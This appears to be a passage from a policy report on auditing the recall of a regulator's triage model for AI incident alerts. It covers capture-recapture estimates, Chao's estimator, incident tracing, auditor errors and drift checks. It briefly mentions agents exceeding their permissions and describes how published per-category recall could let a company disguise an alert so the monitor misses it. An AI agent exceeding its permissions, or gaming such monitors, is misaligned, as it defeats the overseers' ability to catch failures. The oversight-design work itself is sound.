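To estimate how many serious alerts are in the unread pile, the agency needs two searches that each cover all 10,000 alerts. The second could be another model, whose flagged alerts staff would also read. The estimate is reliable only if the two searches make independent errors. Suppose each finds 45 of the 50 serious alerts:

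| Correlation between errors | Serious alerts both find | Estimated total | Alerts that at least one finds | Serious alerts both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.5 | 50 | 49.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 42.75 | 47.4 | 47.25 | 2.75 |

If the correlation were 0.5, close to what researchers have measured between language models on other tasks, the agency would conclude that almost no serious alerts had been missed when nearly three had been. A weaker but more independent search would be better. If a keyword search written by staff found only 20 serious alerts, and 18 of them were among the model's 45, the estimated total would be 45 × 20 ÷ 18 = 50.

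Some alerts are harder to find than others whatever the method. Chao's estimator makes some allowance for this when there are several searches, by comparing the number of alerts that only one search found with the number that exactly two found:

estimated misses = (found once)² ÷ (2 × found twice)

If six alerts turned up once and nine turned up twice, about two are still missing. When some alerts are much harder to find than others, this figure is closer to a minimum than to a best guess. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) tested the estimator in simulated document review, where it worked well for deciding when people could stop reading. The simulations compared two stopping rules, one that required only the estimate to meet the target and one that required a 95% confidence interval to meet it. An agency looking for dangerous failures should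 probably use the confidence interval, which is the more cautious rule.

### Tracing incidents back to early alerts

An agency can also find missed alerts after a company reports an incident or a journalist uncovers one. Staff can search the stored alerts for early signs of the incident and check how the model ranked them. If a monitor had sent an alert about the visa application in May, the agency could have looked it up when Anthropic's incident report arrived in October.

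Suppose that in one year staff trace 24 incidents to earlier alerts and find that the model had flagged alerts about 18 of them. This suggests that the model catches 75% of such incidents, although with so few cases the true figure could be between about 53% and 90%. The method uses real incidents and measures recall by incident instead of by alert.

This method works only if the incidents became known without the model's help, and it can't count incidents that no one discovers. The results also arrive late, by five months in the visa case.

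Hindsight is another problem, because forty lines of log that mention an address look alarming once staff know it belonged to the State Department. The agency should mix the old alert with ordinary alerts from the same week and give them to a reader who hasn't heard about the incident. If that reader also dismisses the old alert, the fault may lie more in what the alert left out than in the model's ranking.

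### Mistakes in the audit

Auditors also make mistakes, and when serious alerts are rare, a few mistakes can badly distort the estimate of recall. Suppose an auditor reads 2,000 unflagged alerts and wrongly calls 0.5% of the harmless ones serious. The audit then reports about 11 misses, only one of them real. Scaling up to all 9,557 unflagged alerts gives an estimate of 53 misses and a recall of 46%, when the true recall is 90%. To catch these errors, a second person can read the 11 alerts in under two hours, and a panel can settle the disagreements.

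Auditors who overlook serious alerts are a harder problem, because nobody rereads the alerts they dismiss. They are especially likely to overlook a serious alert if they know the model has already rejected it. Grossman and Cormack compare such auditors to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answer. The audit therefore needs the same shuffling and hidden scores as the random readings in a ranked queue.

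Sometimes there is no clear right answer, as when the two experts in the MIT pilot disagreed about severity. Grossman and Cormack say that an expert who reviewed a whole collection would score about 65% on both recall and precision if a second expert's judgements served as the answer key. A majority vote of three experts might score about 75%. A triage model with a measured recall of 75% could therefore be about as good as the answer key allows.

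Gilbert's order treats a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with a good review, but says the quality of the review also depends on whether the missed documents were new and important or merely duplicates. An AI regulator should judge its missed alerts the same way.

### Changes after a model update

A good audit result may no longer hold after the supplier updates the model. The agency can check for changes by having the model score the same set of old alerts every day. If the scores shift by more than they normally do between runs, the model has changed, because the alerts haven't. This check is much faster than a full revalidation, which the agency would still need before switching suppliers.

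A fixed set can't reveal that the incoming alerts have changed, for example because a company has started using a new kind of agent. For this the agency needs fresh seeded alerts and fresh audit samples. Suppose it adds 25 seeded alerts a week and investigates whenever the model misses six or more:

| Model's true recall | Chance of an alarm in a given week |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 70% | 81% |

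The agency would have one or two false alarms a year. It would usually notice a fall to 70% within a week, but a fall to 80% could take a few weeks. To detect small declines sooner, it would need to seed more alerts or accept more false alarms.

Staff can track the number of flagged alerts without extra work, and a change can warn them of a problem, but it may have several causes. At the hypothetical agency, a fall from 443 to 350 in one month would be far too large to be chance. The model might have become less sensitive, a company might have repaired an oversensitive monitor, or a company's monitor might have stopped working. Staff can distinguish the first explanation from the other two by running the model on the fixed set.

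### Who runs the audit and who sees the results

The office that runs the triage model has an interest in a good result, and the supplier has a stronger one, so the supplier certainly shouldn't choose the audit sample. In a lawsuit, the opposing party can check the review. Under Gilbert's order, that party receives a table of all 3,000 documents with the expert's decision on each, and copies of the relevant documents that the review missed, except those protected by legal privilege. Nobody has a similar right to see a regulator's missed alerts. An inspector general or an outside body such as GAO could check them instead, with access to confidential alerts.

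Even a separate testing office needs someone to check its work. In 2019, GAO reported that two TSA offices ran covert tests but that only one had a new process that produced good-quality results. The other relied largely on its officials' professional judgement to decide what to test. An AI regulator whose auditors chose seeded alerts this way could miss failures its staff hadn't thought of.

Publishing the results would let outsiders judge whether the model is good enough, but it could also help people who want an alert to be ignored. If an agency revealed that its model caught 95% of alerts about cyberattacks but only 60% of those about agents that exceed their permissions, a company could describe a cyberattack as an agent exceeding its permissions to make the model more likely to miss it. The US government has kept similar results secret. A 2017 GAO report on aviation security leaves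 out the results of TSA's covert tests because TSA considered them classified or sensitive. A rough figure for that year's tests reached the press anyway, but the public couldn't check it.

An agency could publish its overall recall each quarter and hold back the results for each category until it had fixed the weaknesses. It should include the counts behind the figure, because a recall of 90% based on 20 seeded alerts is much weaker evidence than the same figure based on 500. Companies don't always want to share such counts. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, mentions a case against Uber in which the two sides agreed that the company would disclose its recall but not on whether it also had to disclose the numbers used to calculate it. Ahmadia and colleagues add that federal courts have ruled on these questions too rarely to provide a clear standard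 for a successful review. An AI regulator would therefore have to set its own standard for recall, and should do so before the first audit, when nobody yet knows whether the model will meet it.
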